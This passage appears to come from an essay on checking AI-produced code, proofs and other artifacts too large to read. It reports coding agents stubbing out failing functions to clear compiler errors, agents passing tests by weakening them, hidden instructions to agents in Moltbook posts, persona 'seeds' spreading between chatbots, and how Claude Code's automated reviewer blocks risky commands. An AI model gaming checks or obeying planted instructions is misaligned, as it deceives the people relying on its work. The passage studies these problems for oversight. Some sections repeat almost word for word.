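That proposal matters for judging what people pass on when they share a seed, and CivAI's account gives it some support. Lopez reports that GPT-4o takes up the spiral themes without a seed and with little encouragement. But a commenter who had been through an episode of this kind said that one compact "personality sigil" brought back the same persona in several companies' models, though reasoning models tended to drop it. Nobody in these accounts had run a fair test, which would resemble the cache swaps in the experiments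 on latent vectors. Researchers would give the same model one seed, a different seed or a dull paragraph of the same length, and have people who didn't know which was which compare the personas.

About half the accounts Lopez tracked stopped posting this material after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, though the model returned within days. This fits the idea that the effect depends heavily on the receiving model, but users may also have lost interest or grown wary for other reasons.

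### Base64 is a code without a key

A user who pasted the base64 messages would have seen long strings of letters and digits. Lopez decoded them and found, among other things, a commitment to non-violence and a plan for spreading seeds, with a schedule of three short posts a day on X. She presumes the users no longer knew what they were passing on.

They could easily have found out, because anyone can decode base64 with a free tool. Base64 is an encoding, a public rule for writing data in a limited set of characters. It splits every three bytes, or 24 bits, into four groups of six bits and replaces each group with one of 64 characters, so "pay" becomes "cGF5". Encryption also produces gibberish, but reversing it requires a key. Encrypted reasoning often arrives in base64 too, and decoding it yields only bytes that look random.

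Anyone who recognised the format could therefore decode the strings. The carrier should use an ordinary decoder, because asking a chatbot to translate the message also delivers the message to it. Once she has decoded it, she can read the content, but as with any other seed, she can't tell from reading it what it will do to the next model. Symbols are harder because they may have no settled meaning. When Lopez asked several models to translate one emoji message, the translations shared vague themes and little else, and one response described the message as meaningless.

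### Moltbook and the secret language that wasn't

Unreadable or private messages between machines attract news coverage that can mislead. Early in 2026, AI agents on Moltbook, a discussion site where only agents may post, appeared to ask for encrypted channels that humans couldn't read. Some outlets reported that the agents wanted a secret language. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a researcher traced the three screenshots that had spread furthest. Two led back to people who were promoting messaging apps for AI, and the post in the other one had never existed.

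Kahn compares this with an experiment at Facebook in 2017, in which two chatbots learned to bargain over books, hats and balls. Their training did not reward proper English, and they drifted into phrases like "i i can i i i everything else", which meant roughly "I'll have three and you have the rest". The researchers changed the settings because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, though newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm.

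The agents in the 2017 experiment did develop a shorthand, because training rewarded whatever won the bargain. The agents on Moltbook weren't being trained while they posted. Their models had already been trained on science fiction, many human requests to continue a chat in private, and probably coverage of the Facebook story, so the agents were likely to write a post asking for a private channel. Dhruv Batra, who worked on the 2017 experiment, called it "an echo of an echo of an echo". But he expects that agents trained by trial and error to cooperate might develop private languages, as agents in several experiments already have.

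One analysis found that 2.6 per cent of Moltbook posts contained hidden instructions to agents. The agents reading these posts had access to their owners' computers.

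## Machine-generated code too large to review

A programmer can usually work out what a line of code does in a few seconds. The developer who had twenty minutes left in her afternoon to review a pull request of several thousand lines could have explained any line she looked at, but she didn't have time to find out whether the code as a whole did what she wanted.

Machine-generated code is hard to review both because there is so much of it and because many faults come from how lines interact. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, gives an example from his port of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. One new line called a library to close a communication channel. The library keeps the channel's memory address and finishes closing the channel a moment later, but by then Rust has freed that memory, so the library would use the freed memory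 and then free it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible. To see the fault, a reader had to know how the library behaves as well as what the line does. An AI reviewer caught it before the code was merged.

### How a change gets into a program

Most teams keep their code in a shared repository with one main version. A change usually gets there as follows:

1. The author, who may be a person or an agent, edits a separate copy called a branch and saves the work in steps called commits.
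2. The author opens a pull request, which shows a description and the diff, a list of the lines added and removed.
3. Software runs the project's automated tests on the changed version.
4. One or more reviewers read the diff, comment on it, and either approve it or ask for changes.
5. Someone merges the branch into the main version.
6. Later, the team builds a release from the main version and users install it.

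Some projects require a reviewer to approve a pull request before anyone can merge it. The approval covers the entire pull request, even if the reviewer read only part of it. The diff leaves out most of the unchanged code, so the reviewer has to remember or look up whatever the new lines might affect.

### How many hours careful reading takes

In 2006, Jason Cohen of SmartBear, which sells code review software, published figures from about 2,500 reviews at Cisco in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*. Reviewers did best when they read fewer than 300 lines an hour. Rates up to 500 were acceptable, but he expected reviewers who went faster to miss a significant share of the defects. He also advised against reviewing more than 400 lines at once or for longer than 90 minutes. At 300 lines an hour, the developer could read 100 lines before she left.

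Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, not counting comments. Over 11 days in May 2026, Sumner supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time as they translated it. The change he merged added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all in those 11 days, at eight hours a day, he would have had to read about 11,500 lines an hour.

GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its coding agent, Copilot, produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026). Someone working 40 hours a week would have had about 580 hours to review the code in that time, and would have had to read about 1,400 lines an hour.

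| Code to read | Lines | Hours needed at 300 lines an hour | Hours one person had | Full-time readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, at the length of the original | 535,496 | 1,785 | 88 | 20 |
| Bun, every line added | 1,009,272 | 3,364 | 88 | 38 |
| GitHub's rewrite | 800,000 | 2,667 | 580 | 5 |

At Cohen's rate of 300 lines an hour, Sumner could have carefully read 26,400 lines in 88 hours, or 2.6 per cent of what he merged. At 500 lines an hour, he could have read 4.4 per cent. The table overestimates how much he could have read, since nobody can read code closely for eight hours a day, and anyone checking a translation also has to read the original. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and keeping up would have taken 260 people reading at Cohen's rate.

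Reading the code would also have cost more than generating it. Sumner puts the cost of the model's work at around $165,000 at Anthropic's prices. At an assumed $100 an hour, 3,364 hours of reading would cost about $336,000.

The shortage of hours was partly a choice. Sumner could have delayed the merge while colleagues read the code, but he had ruled out any plan that held up fixes and new features for a year. GitHub's case is less clear. Five people working full time could have read all 800,000 lines as the agents produced them. That would have been expensive, but a company of GitHub's size could easily have afforded it. Jovanović reports that no human read all of the code.

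### What Sumner relied on

Sumner put much of his own effort into the process that produced the code. Before the agents wrote anything, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Claude wrote this up as a guide, which he read. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

Two other copies of Claude reviewed every line. They saw only the diff, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner watched the outputs for most of the 11 days, and when he saw a recurring fault, he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. When the agents had to clear about 16,000 compiler errors, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. After noticing this pattern, he told the reviewers to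 reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Both habits stopped within hours, and the change corrected far more code than he could have read.

He also had an unusually good set of tests, which made more than a million individual checks on each of three operating systems. Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check both the old and new versions. Sumner merged only after every test had passed on all platforms and he had confirmed that the software was really running them. His own review consisted of checking that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies and reading "a lot of the code" beside the Zig original.

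He reports that the port is known to have broken 19 things that worked before, and says the team has fixed them all. That is about one for every 53,000 lines added, counting only the faults that someone has noticed. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one, so users may well be better off. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and his article shows off both. But he describes the mistakes in enough detail to see what the checks missed.

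One bug lowered the number of long filenames Bun could store. The original set the size of each storage block at 2,048 or more, depending on the list. The port used 64, with a comment marking this as a placeholder until a later phase of the work. This reduced the maximum number of filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The bug was missed in two AI reviews and a million checks. A person who read the comment would probably have asked whether the later phase ever happened, so human reading could still have helped.

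Reviewers can instead choose which lines to read. When Sumner wrote his account, about 27,000 of Bun's roughly 780,000 lines of Rust were inside blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler doesn't enforce all its usual rules about memory. At 300 lines an hour, one person could read those in 90 hours, a little over two working weeks. That review would target the kind of fault that led him to leave Zig, but it could easily miss a wrong number elsewhere in the code.

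### GitHub's smaller steps

GitHub's engineers replaced one component of the Copilot runtime per pull request and put out 135 releases during the rewrite, according to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests and lists automated testing and human review among the methods. The engineer Stephen Toub led most of the work, and his teammates reviewed it.

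Smaller steps make faults easier to find, because if a release that changed one component breaks something, the team knows where to look and only a few days' work is in doubt. But the steps were still large by Cohen's standard. If the 128 pull requests account for all the new code, they averaged 6,250 lines, about 16 times his limit for a single review, and each would take nearly 21 hours to read carefully. Toub estimates that the project took roughly three weeks of his time. If he had spent all of it reading at that rate, he could have covered about 36,000 lines, or 4.5 per cent of the new code.

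*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) presents the migration as impractical before agents reduced the work of writing code. Much of that saving would have been lost if people had needed to read every line carefully.

Julien Danjou, a developer who can't write Rust, also used AI to port a program to it, one command at a time. He calls Bun's single enormous change a gamble but doesn't mock it, because he thinks his own method would have taken most of a year on a program of Bun's size. His case also shows that developers may be unable to inspect code of any length if they don't know the language. They can run the program and compare its output with the old version's, but they gain little from reading the diff.

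All three projects were ports, which suit this way of working. Engineer's Codex says the existing program serves as a specification, although agents tend to miss its hidden behaviour. New software has no old version to compare it with. OpenAI says three of its engineers started an internal project from an empty repository and directed agents that wrote about a million lines in five months. The team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. At an average of about 670 lines per pull request, each engineer's share was about 2,300 lines a day. Reading them at 300 lines an hour would take nearly eight hours, leaving no time to direct the agents.

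### How people review AI-written changes

These projects are exceptional. For more ordinary ones, researchers can study public pull requests, which record when someone opened and merged each change and what people wrote about it.

Some pull requests are merged too quickly for anyone to have reviewed them on the pull request page. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, a 2026 analysis of 33,707 pull requests written by coding agents, found that 28.3 per cent were merged in under a minute. At Cohen's rate, a reviewer can cover five lines in a minute. Some of these changes may have been that short, and some developers had probably read the code in their own editor before opening the pull request. The public record doesn't show which developers merged the code without reading it.

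Where projects do review agents' work, they often change it or turn it down. *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, a 2025 study by Watanabe, Li and colleagues, examined 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. Maintainers merged 83.8 per cent of them, compared with 91.0 per cent of human-written ones. Of the merged Claude Code pull requests, 54.9 per cent went in without further modification. Microsoft ran a ten-month trial of GitHub's coding agent on the core of .NET, a software platform where mistakes can affect many programs. The agent opened 878 pull requests, and the team merged 535 of them, or 61 per cent. The maintainers in both cases didn't approve everything, but as with permission prompts, a rejection rate doesn't show whether they rejected the right ones.

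Evidence on review time and defects comes mainly from companies that sell software to engineering teams. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring those teams, reported in 2025 that developers on teams with heavy AI use merged 98 per cent more pull requests, while review times rose by 91 per cent. Longer review times may mean closer reading or longer queues. Later that year, CodeRabbit, whose product reviews code automatically, compared 320 AI-assisted pull requests with 150 human-written ones. Its tool found 10.83 issues per AI-assisted pull request and 6.45 per human-written one. If the difference is real, reviewers have more changes to read and more issues to find in each.

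The code-analysis company Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 developers and published the results in January 2026. Ninety-six per cent said they didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent said they always checked it before committing it.

In research by Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers took an agent's plan as a faithful guide to its actions and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automated checks on individual parts of a program. They had become "cognitively distant from the code they must review", which made even simple problems hard to find and fix.

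Both shortcuts save reading, but either can fail without any sign on the screen. The plan the developer approved at one o'clock is a poor guide to the thousands of lines that followed. The agent also wrote some of the tests itself. If the agent misunderstood what the login system should do, its tests probably contain the same misunderstanding and will pass anyway. Bun's tests were better evidence because they existed before the port and the team didn't skip or delete any.

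None of these studies planted known defects in AI-written pull requests and counted how many human reviewers caught, so they don't give a detection rate for code review like the 13.6 per cent Anthropic measured for single commands.

### Thompson's compiler

Suppose the company found 38 readers and they went through every line. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, argued in 1984 that they still wouldn't know what the program does. Computers don't run source code, the text that programmers read. A compiler, itself a program, first translates it into machine instructions. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson explained how a compiler could betray everyone who used it:

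1. He changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a hidden password that always works. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see this.
2. He adds a second change. Whenever the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes into the copy.
3. He compiles this version once and installs the result.
4. He deletes both changes from the source.

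The source code of both the login program and the compiler is now clean. But the installed compiler still adds the hidden password to the login program, and it still inserts the same trick into any new compiler it builds from the clean source. Reading the source code of either program would not reveal this. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

One of Bun's regressions came from an accidental gap between source and program. A line in the Zig version both checked a condition and added a file to a list. The Rust version looked almost the same, but it used a kind of check that Rust leaves out of release builds. Test builds worked correctly, but the program that users installed never added the file. A reader who knew this rule of Rust could have spotted the fault in the source, whereas no reader could find Thompson's trick that way, because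 the source is clean.

The argument applies equally to human-written code, so by itself it gives no reason to trust AI-written code less. It does limit how much reviewers would gain from having enough time to read the code. It also matters more when one tool has several roles. Thompson's trick survives because the compiler builds its own successor. Since June 2026, Claude Code has run on the version of Bun that Claude wrote and other copies of Claude reviewed. Nobody has reported anything like a hidden password there, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch. But a weakness shared by the writing and reviewing copies would be harder to detect than one an unrelated reviewer might notice.

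Thompson suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software than to trust a statement that it contains no Trojan horse. When an agent writes a million lines, the nearest equivalents to those people are the engineer who supervised it and the company that trained it, but neither wrote the code in the sense he meant. Testing the compiled program partly addresses this problem, since Bun's tests would catch a compiler fault that changed any behaviour they cover, though not a secret password that no test tries.

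### Libraries that nobody reads either

The developer might reply that she has always depended on code she never read. Her login system uses a web framework, a database, an operating system and a compiler, which together contain many millions of lines. Nobody would call her negligent for not reading them, so it may seem unfair to expect her to read the few thousand lines an agent wrote.

Programmers can have good reasons to trust code they haven't read, as they do with a well-known library. Few of those reasons apply to new code when it first arrives.

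Many people use the library, so if version 4.2 loses data, someone will probably have complained before the developer installs it. Code that an agent wrote this afternoon has had no users. Bun's users can test its port quickly, because people download Bun more than 22 million times a month and Sumner offered the port as a preview before its official release. The company's payment software has only one user, which would be the first to discover any fault.

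Evidence about a library also applies to a fixed version. Ten thousand users of version 4.2 have all run the same code, and the developer can stay on that version. An agent may rewrite a function each time someone asks for a small change, so a month without problems is little evidence about a function it rewrote yesterday. A team can regain some of this stability by freezing a version, but it gives up some of the speed it adopted the agent for.

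Reputation gives people some reason to trust AI-generated code they haven't reviewed, but less than it gives them to trust a software library. A library's maintainers have a record with that library and would suffer if it failed. An AI company's reputation is better evidence about the code its systems produce in general than about any one piece of it.

A library's author also usually understood the code when writing it, and users can ask that person why a strange line is there. Some of that understanding carries over to a port. Sumner says that anyone who understands the original Zig can understand the Rust, because the agents translated it so literally. OpenAI's project had no earlier human-written code, so people could understand it only by reading what the agents produced or watching it run.

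These supports have failed for libraries too. In 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test system were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, a compression tool included in many Linux systems. Someone had spent over two years earning the trust of the tool's maintainer before adding the backdoor. Part of the attack was in the packaged release but not in the public repository, so reading the repository wouldn't have revealed all of it. Reputation and public source code had both failed, but having many users helped because one of them investigated the delay.

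The comparison with libraries does suggest a practical option for the developer. If the agent wrote 3,000 lines of its own password handling, she can reject the pull request and ask for a version that uses an established library. The new code might then be about 100 lines, which she has time to read.

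## Checks that do not require understanding

A developer can reject a long pull request and ask for one short enough to read, but encrypted state, caches, and some large programs can't be made readable this way. People who handle these artifacts need substitute checks, which establish some property of an artifact without anyone understanding its content.

| Check | What it establishes | What people must still trust | Artifacts it suits |
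|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | This file is identical to an earlier one | The place where they got the hash | Any file, including encrypted state and caches |
| Digital signature | The holder of a key signed exactly these bytes | That the holder kept the key safe and knew what the bytes would do | Software releases, messages, transactions |
| Provenance record | Where the artifact is supposed to have come from | Whoever wrote the record | Training data, summaries, caches |
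| Reproducible build | This source code produces this program | The source code and the tools that translate it | Compiled code |
| Tests | The program behaved correctly in the cases tried | Whoever chose the cases | Code, and whole agents |
| Machine-checked proof | A stated property holds in every case | The statement, its definitions, the axioms and the checker | Mathematics, and code with a short specification |
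| Limits | Harm of one kind can't exceed a fixed amount | The software that enforces the limit | Anything that acts through a channel someone controls |
| Review by another AI | A reviewer with a known error rate found no problem | That new cases resemble the ones used to measure it | Commands, code and other readable text |

None of these checks shows that an artifact is safe in general. A person still has to work out which property she needs.

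### Checking where a file came from

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters from a file of any size, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different result. Suppose the company with the payment agent records the hash of each sealed block in the evening and computes it again in the morning. If the two match, nobody has altered the block overnight, unless they could also change the recorded hash. The block may still have been harmful when the first hash was recorded.

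A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a private key. Matthew Green found that encrypted reasoning seems to have no such signature, so the customer can't check for herself where a block of it came from.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, prints the statement, which takes up two lines of Lean. In ordinary notation, it is:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

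The hypothesis excludes the negative even numbers, which mathematicians have long known to be zeros of the zeta function. The statement also excludes 1, because the zeta function has no value there but Lean requires every function to have some value everywhere.

A reader also has to know what "ζ" means in the code. Its definition is in Mathlib, a shared library built up since 2017. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the library's size at over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems. If a mistake in the definition had produced a function with no zeros apart from the excluded ones, the statement would be true but worthless, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

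There are good reasons to think that this didn't happen.

In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes con-leche, a Lean kernel that Claude wrote under close human supervision. It comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so the assurance is partly circular, but a bug in the official kernel would undermine it only by causing that kernel to accept a faulty proof about con-leche. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also introduce an error, so there is a second version in another programming language, with its own proof that it follows the same method.

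Breitner, who led this work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. However, *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones and recommends the strictest checks for them.

The employee has to read the policy, but not the code. This policy allows any number of $5,000 payments. It also doesn't cover changes to the list, so an agent could put a thief's bank details in the supplier file and then pay the thief without breaking the policy.

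Most of the other artifacts have no such policy. Software can confirm that a summary contains a particular sentence, but "nothing important is missing" has no formal definition. Nobody knows how to specify which numbers in a cache mean that the first agent thought an invoice was genuine, or which sets of training examples will make a model flatter its users. Cryptographic methods could in principle let a provider prove a fact about encrypted reasoning without revealing the text, but the provider would still have to state that fact precisely.

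For that, Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model, which blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment where human testers rejected 13.6 per cent. Anthropic has described how a proposed action gets a decision:

1. The software applies the user's own rules first. These can allow an action, forbid it or send it to her.
2. It lets through actions that only read, and most edits inside the project folder.
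3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewing model, which first gives a quick yes or no with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the same material again and reasons before it decides.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.

The second look makes the system bearable to use. Out of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick filter alone would have blocked about 850 harmless ones. With the second look, the system would still have blocked only about 40 of them.

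A provenance record describes how an artifact was made, such as which model wrote it and from what material. It would help with data like OLMo 3's training pairs, where the problem was which models had written the answers, and a reader could not detect this from any single answer. But people can falsify these records, and an accurate one is useful only to someone who knows how the named model tends to behave.

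With a reproducible build, several people compile the same source code and compare the results byte for byte. This can expose a program that doesn't match its published source, but if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, all their copies will contain Thompson's hidden password and the comparison won't reveal it.

Tests check what a program does, which is closer to what most people want to know. They cover only the cases someone thought of. For example, Bun's million checks missed the lower limit on filenames. An agent can also pass a test by weakening it. By default, Claude Code's automated reviewer blocks an agent from deleting tests that guard security or forcing them to pass.

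### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

A machine-checked proof covers every case, including the ones nobody thought of. In a well-known example, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

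Alpöge released the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis only as code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics in enough detail for a program called the kernel to check each step against fixed rules of logic. The code is 17 million lines long, and one person reading 300 lines an hour would need about 27 years of full-time work to read it all. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

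A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. They maintain the language and its main mathematical library, Mathlib. They hadn't read the 17 million lines, but they had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
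3. The theorem that the code proves is that statement and not a lookalike.
4. Several independent checkers accept every step.

The first item needs human understanding, and the statement is short. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, prints it in two lines of Lean. In ordinary notation, it is:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

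The hypothesis excludes the negative even numbers, which mathematicians have long known to be zeros of the zeta function. The statement also excludes 1, because the zeta function has no value there but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

A reader also has to know what "ζ" means in the code, and she depends on Mathlib for that definition. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that the library has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems. If a mistake in one definition had produced a function with no zeros apart from the excluded ones, the statement would be true but worthless, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

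That is very unlikely here. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody wrote the statement to suit the proof. The same project also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, a known result whose proof would probably have failed if the definitions were wrong.

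The axioms are the assumptions that a proof may use without justifying them. Lean can list the ones behind any theorem, and the list would reveal a step that the author had left unproved. Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms:

- Two statements that each imply the other count as equal.
- If a collection isn't empty, a proof may pick something from it.
- When a proof groups related objects together, it may treat the members of a group as the same object.

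Comparing the statements guards against the possibility that the code could redefine a familiar name somewhere in its 17 million lines, so that the final theorem looked right but meant something else. The communities therefore wrote the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matches it.

For the last item, people exported the proof as a data file of about 62 gigabytes with no runnable code, since unread code from an AI might do anything when someone compiles it. A checker called nanoda accepted the file after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64 threads. An older version of con-leche didn't support one construction in the proof, so it gave no verdict, as a checker should in that case.

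On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six checkers accepted it. Its statements are identical to the originals, so nobody had to vet them again.

Mathematicians now know the hypothesis is true, but they can't yet explain why in the way they would like. Rubinstein's draft explanation had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen claims it didn't prove. The lack of a full explanation matters less to an approver than to a mathematician, because the approver mostly needs to know whether the property holds.

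### How far to trust the checker

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He has a point, since most people who accept the proof trust that others have read the statement and run the software. But this authority is unusually open, because anyone with about 100 gigabytes of computer memory can repeat the check.

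The software can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the proof, but it was invalid. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that each program had omitted a different check and that the proof relied on both gaps.

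If two checkers each wrongly accept one false proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million. That calculation fails when a person or a model searches for a proof that fools both. Just after the Collatz episode, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura, who created Lean, thinks independent checkers still work if people keep them up to date. He reports that an AI system from OpenAI found further mistakes in the kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, so they don't quite answer Paulson's point, but they show that a second checker can help.

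Lean's developers have since proved properties of the checkers themselves. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under close human supervision. It comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, as long as the set theory behind that proof is consistent. The official kernel checked the proof, which is somewhat circular, but a bug in the kernel would now do harm only if it affected this particular proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still introduce an error. To reduce that risk, the developers made a second version in Rust and proved that it follows the same method.

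Breitner, who led this work, adds in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. But *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones and recommends the strictest checks for them.

### Which artifacts have a short enough specification

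The method worked because two lines and a well-tested library captured what people wanted to know. Formal statements don't always do this, even in mathematics. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still reject any attempted proof of this version. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because the definitions behind a recent AI-generated proof take up about 5,600 lines. Someone reading 300 lines an hour could finish them in about 19 hours, but Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He also reports that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code didn't include a statement of the paper's main theorem.

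Ordinary software is harder to specify. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging website written entirely in Lean. Test suites define what the site must do, and the author proved only a few properties. A port like Bun's can be specified in one sentence, by saying that the new program should do whatever the old one did, but the old program's behavior is defined by half a million lines of Zig, including the bugs.

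People can often specify one important property even when they can't specify the whole program. George Necula built on this in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), a method for running a stranger's program without trusting the stranger:

1. The person who will run the code publishes a safety policy.
2. The author sends the code together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's software works out, from the code and the policy, exactly what the proof has to establish.
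4. A small checker examines the proof. If it passes, the code runs.

The code's author has to find the proof, which is hard, but the recipient only has to check it. If somebody alters the code on the way, either the proof no longer matches the code or the altered code still obeys the policy.

The company could ask for this when an agent writes its payment software. Let the policy be that every payment is at most $5,000 and goes to an account on an approved list L. If the code pays amount a to account k whenever some condition C(a, k) holds, the proof has to establish that

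for all a and k, C(a, k) implies a ≤ 5,000 and k ∈ L

If the agent wrote "a < 10,000" by mistake, a payment of $6,000 would break the rule, so no valid proof exists. The employee has to read the policy, but not the code. The policy allows any number of $5,000 payments. It also doesn't restrict changes to the list, so an agent that had copied a thief's bank details into the supplier file could pay the thief while obeying the policy.

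Most of the other artifacts have no usable specification. Software can confirm that a summary contains a particular sentence, but "nothing important is missing" has no formal definition. Nobody knows how to specify which numbers in a cache mean that the first agent had classed an invoice as genuine, or which sets of training examples will make a model flatter its users. Cryptographic methods could in principle let a provider prove a fact about encrypted reasoning without revealing the text, but the provider would still need to define that fact precisely.

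### Three valid signatures at Bybit

People can misunderstand what a check has established even when the check works perfectly. On 21 February 2025, thieves stole more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, including 401,347 ether. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded.

Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, which stores cryptocurrency offline, and at least three people had to approve any transfer. The attackers had tampered with the web page that the approvers used. It displayed a routine transfer, but the signing device received a transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* quotes Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, as saying the page "showed the correct address". According to CertiK's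 *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, the attackers obtained three valid signatures.

Those signatures established that three keyholders had used their keys on exactly the transaction that went through, but not that any of them knew what it would do. Requiring three people protects a company against one stolen key or one dishonest employee. Here all three relied on the same false page, so adding more signers who used that page would not have helped.

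Engineers call this blind signing, because the signer can't see what she is authorising. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* cites an expert who says the signers approved the transaction without verifying the full details on the hardware device. But signing devices have often shown complicated transactions as raw data or a hash, which few people can interpret. A signer who had a hash from a trusted source could check that the two matched, even though she couldn't tell from the hash where the money was going.

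Wallet makers had already begun to promote an alternative called clear signing, and the theft strengthened their case. The device translates the transaction into readable fields and shows them on its own screen, so a compromised computer can't simply change the display. The wallet maker Ledger proposed a shared format for these translations in 2024. The signer still has to trust whoever wrote the translation, and the translation has to state the transaction's consequence. At Bybit, "calls a function at this address" would have been accurate but unhelpful, whereas "replaces the program that controls this wallet" might have made someone stop.

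People who approve an agent's actions face the same risk, because the approval prompt is also software. A click authorises whatever the computer then executes, even if that differs from the text on the screen.

### Limits on what an artifact can do

A limit works even when nobody knows anything about an artifact's content. Suppose the company's bank refuses to let the agent send more than $10,000 a day, and someone compares the payments with the invoices once a week. The most the company can lose through payments before anyone looks is

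7 × $10,000 = $70,000

This holds whether the agent went wrong because of a forged invoice, a corrupted cache or a missing instruction. The company can lower the figure by checking more often or by reducing the cap, which will delay some genuine payments.

A spending cap limits only the money that leaves through the bank. An agent could still email the supplier list to a competitor, so each channel needs its own limit. Claude Code has one for network access. Commands in its sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, can't reach the internet by default. The agent has to name the sites a command needs, and an approval opens those sites for that command only.

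The limit also has to be somewhere the artifact can't change it. A withdrawal limit inside the program that controlled Bybit's wallet would have disappeared when the attackers replaced the program. The bank's cap is safer, as long as the agent can't log in to the bank's website and raise it.

### How Claude Code's automated reviewer decides

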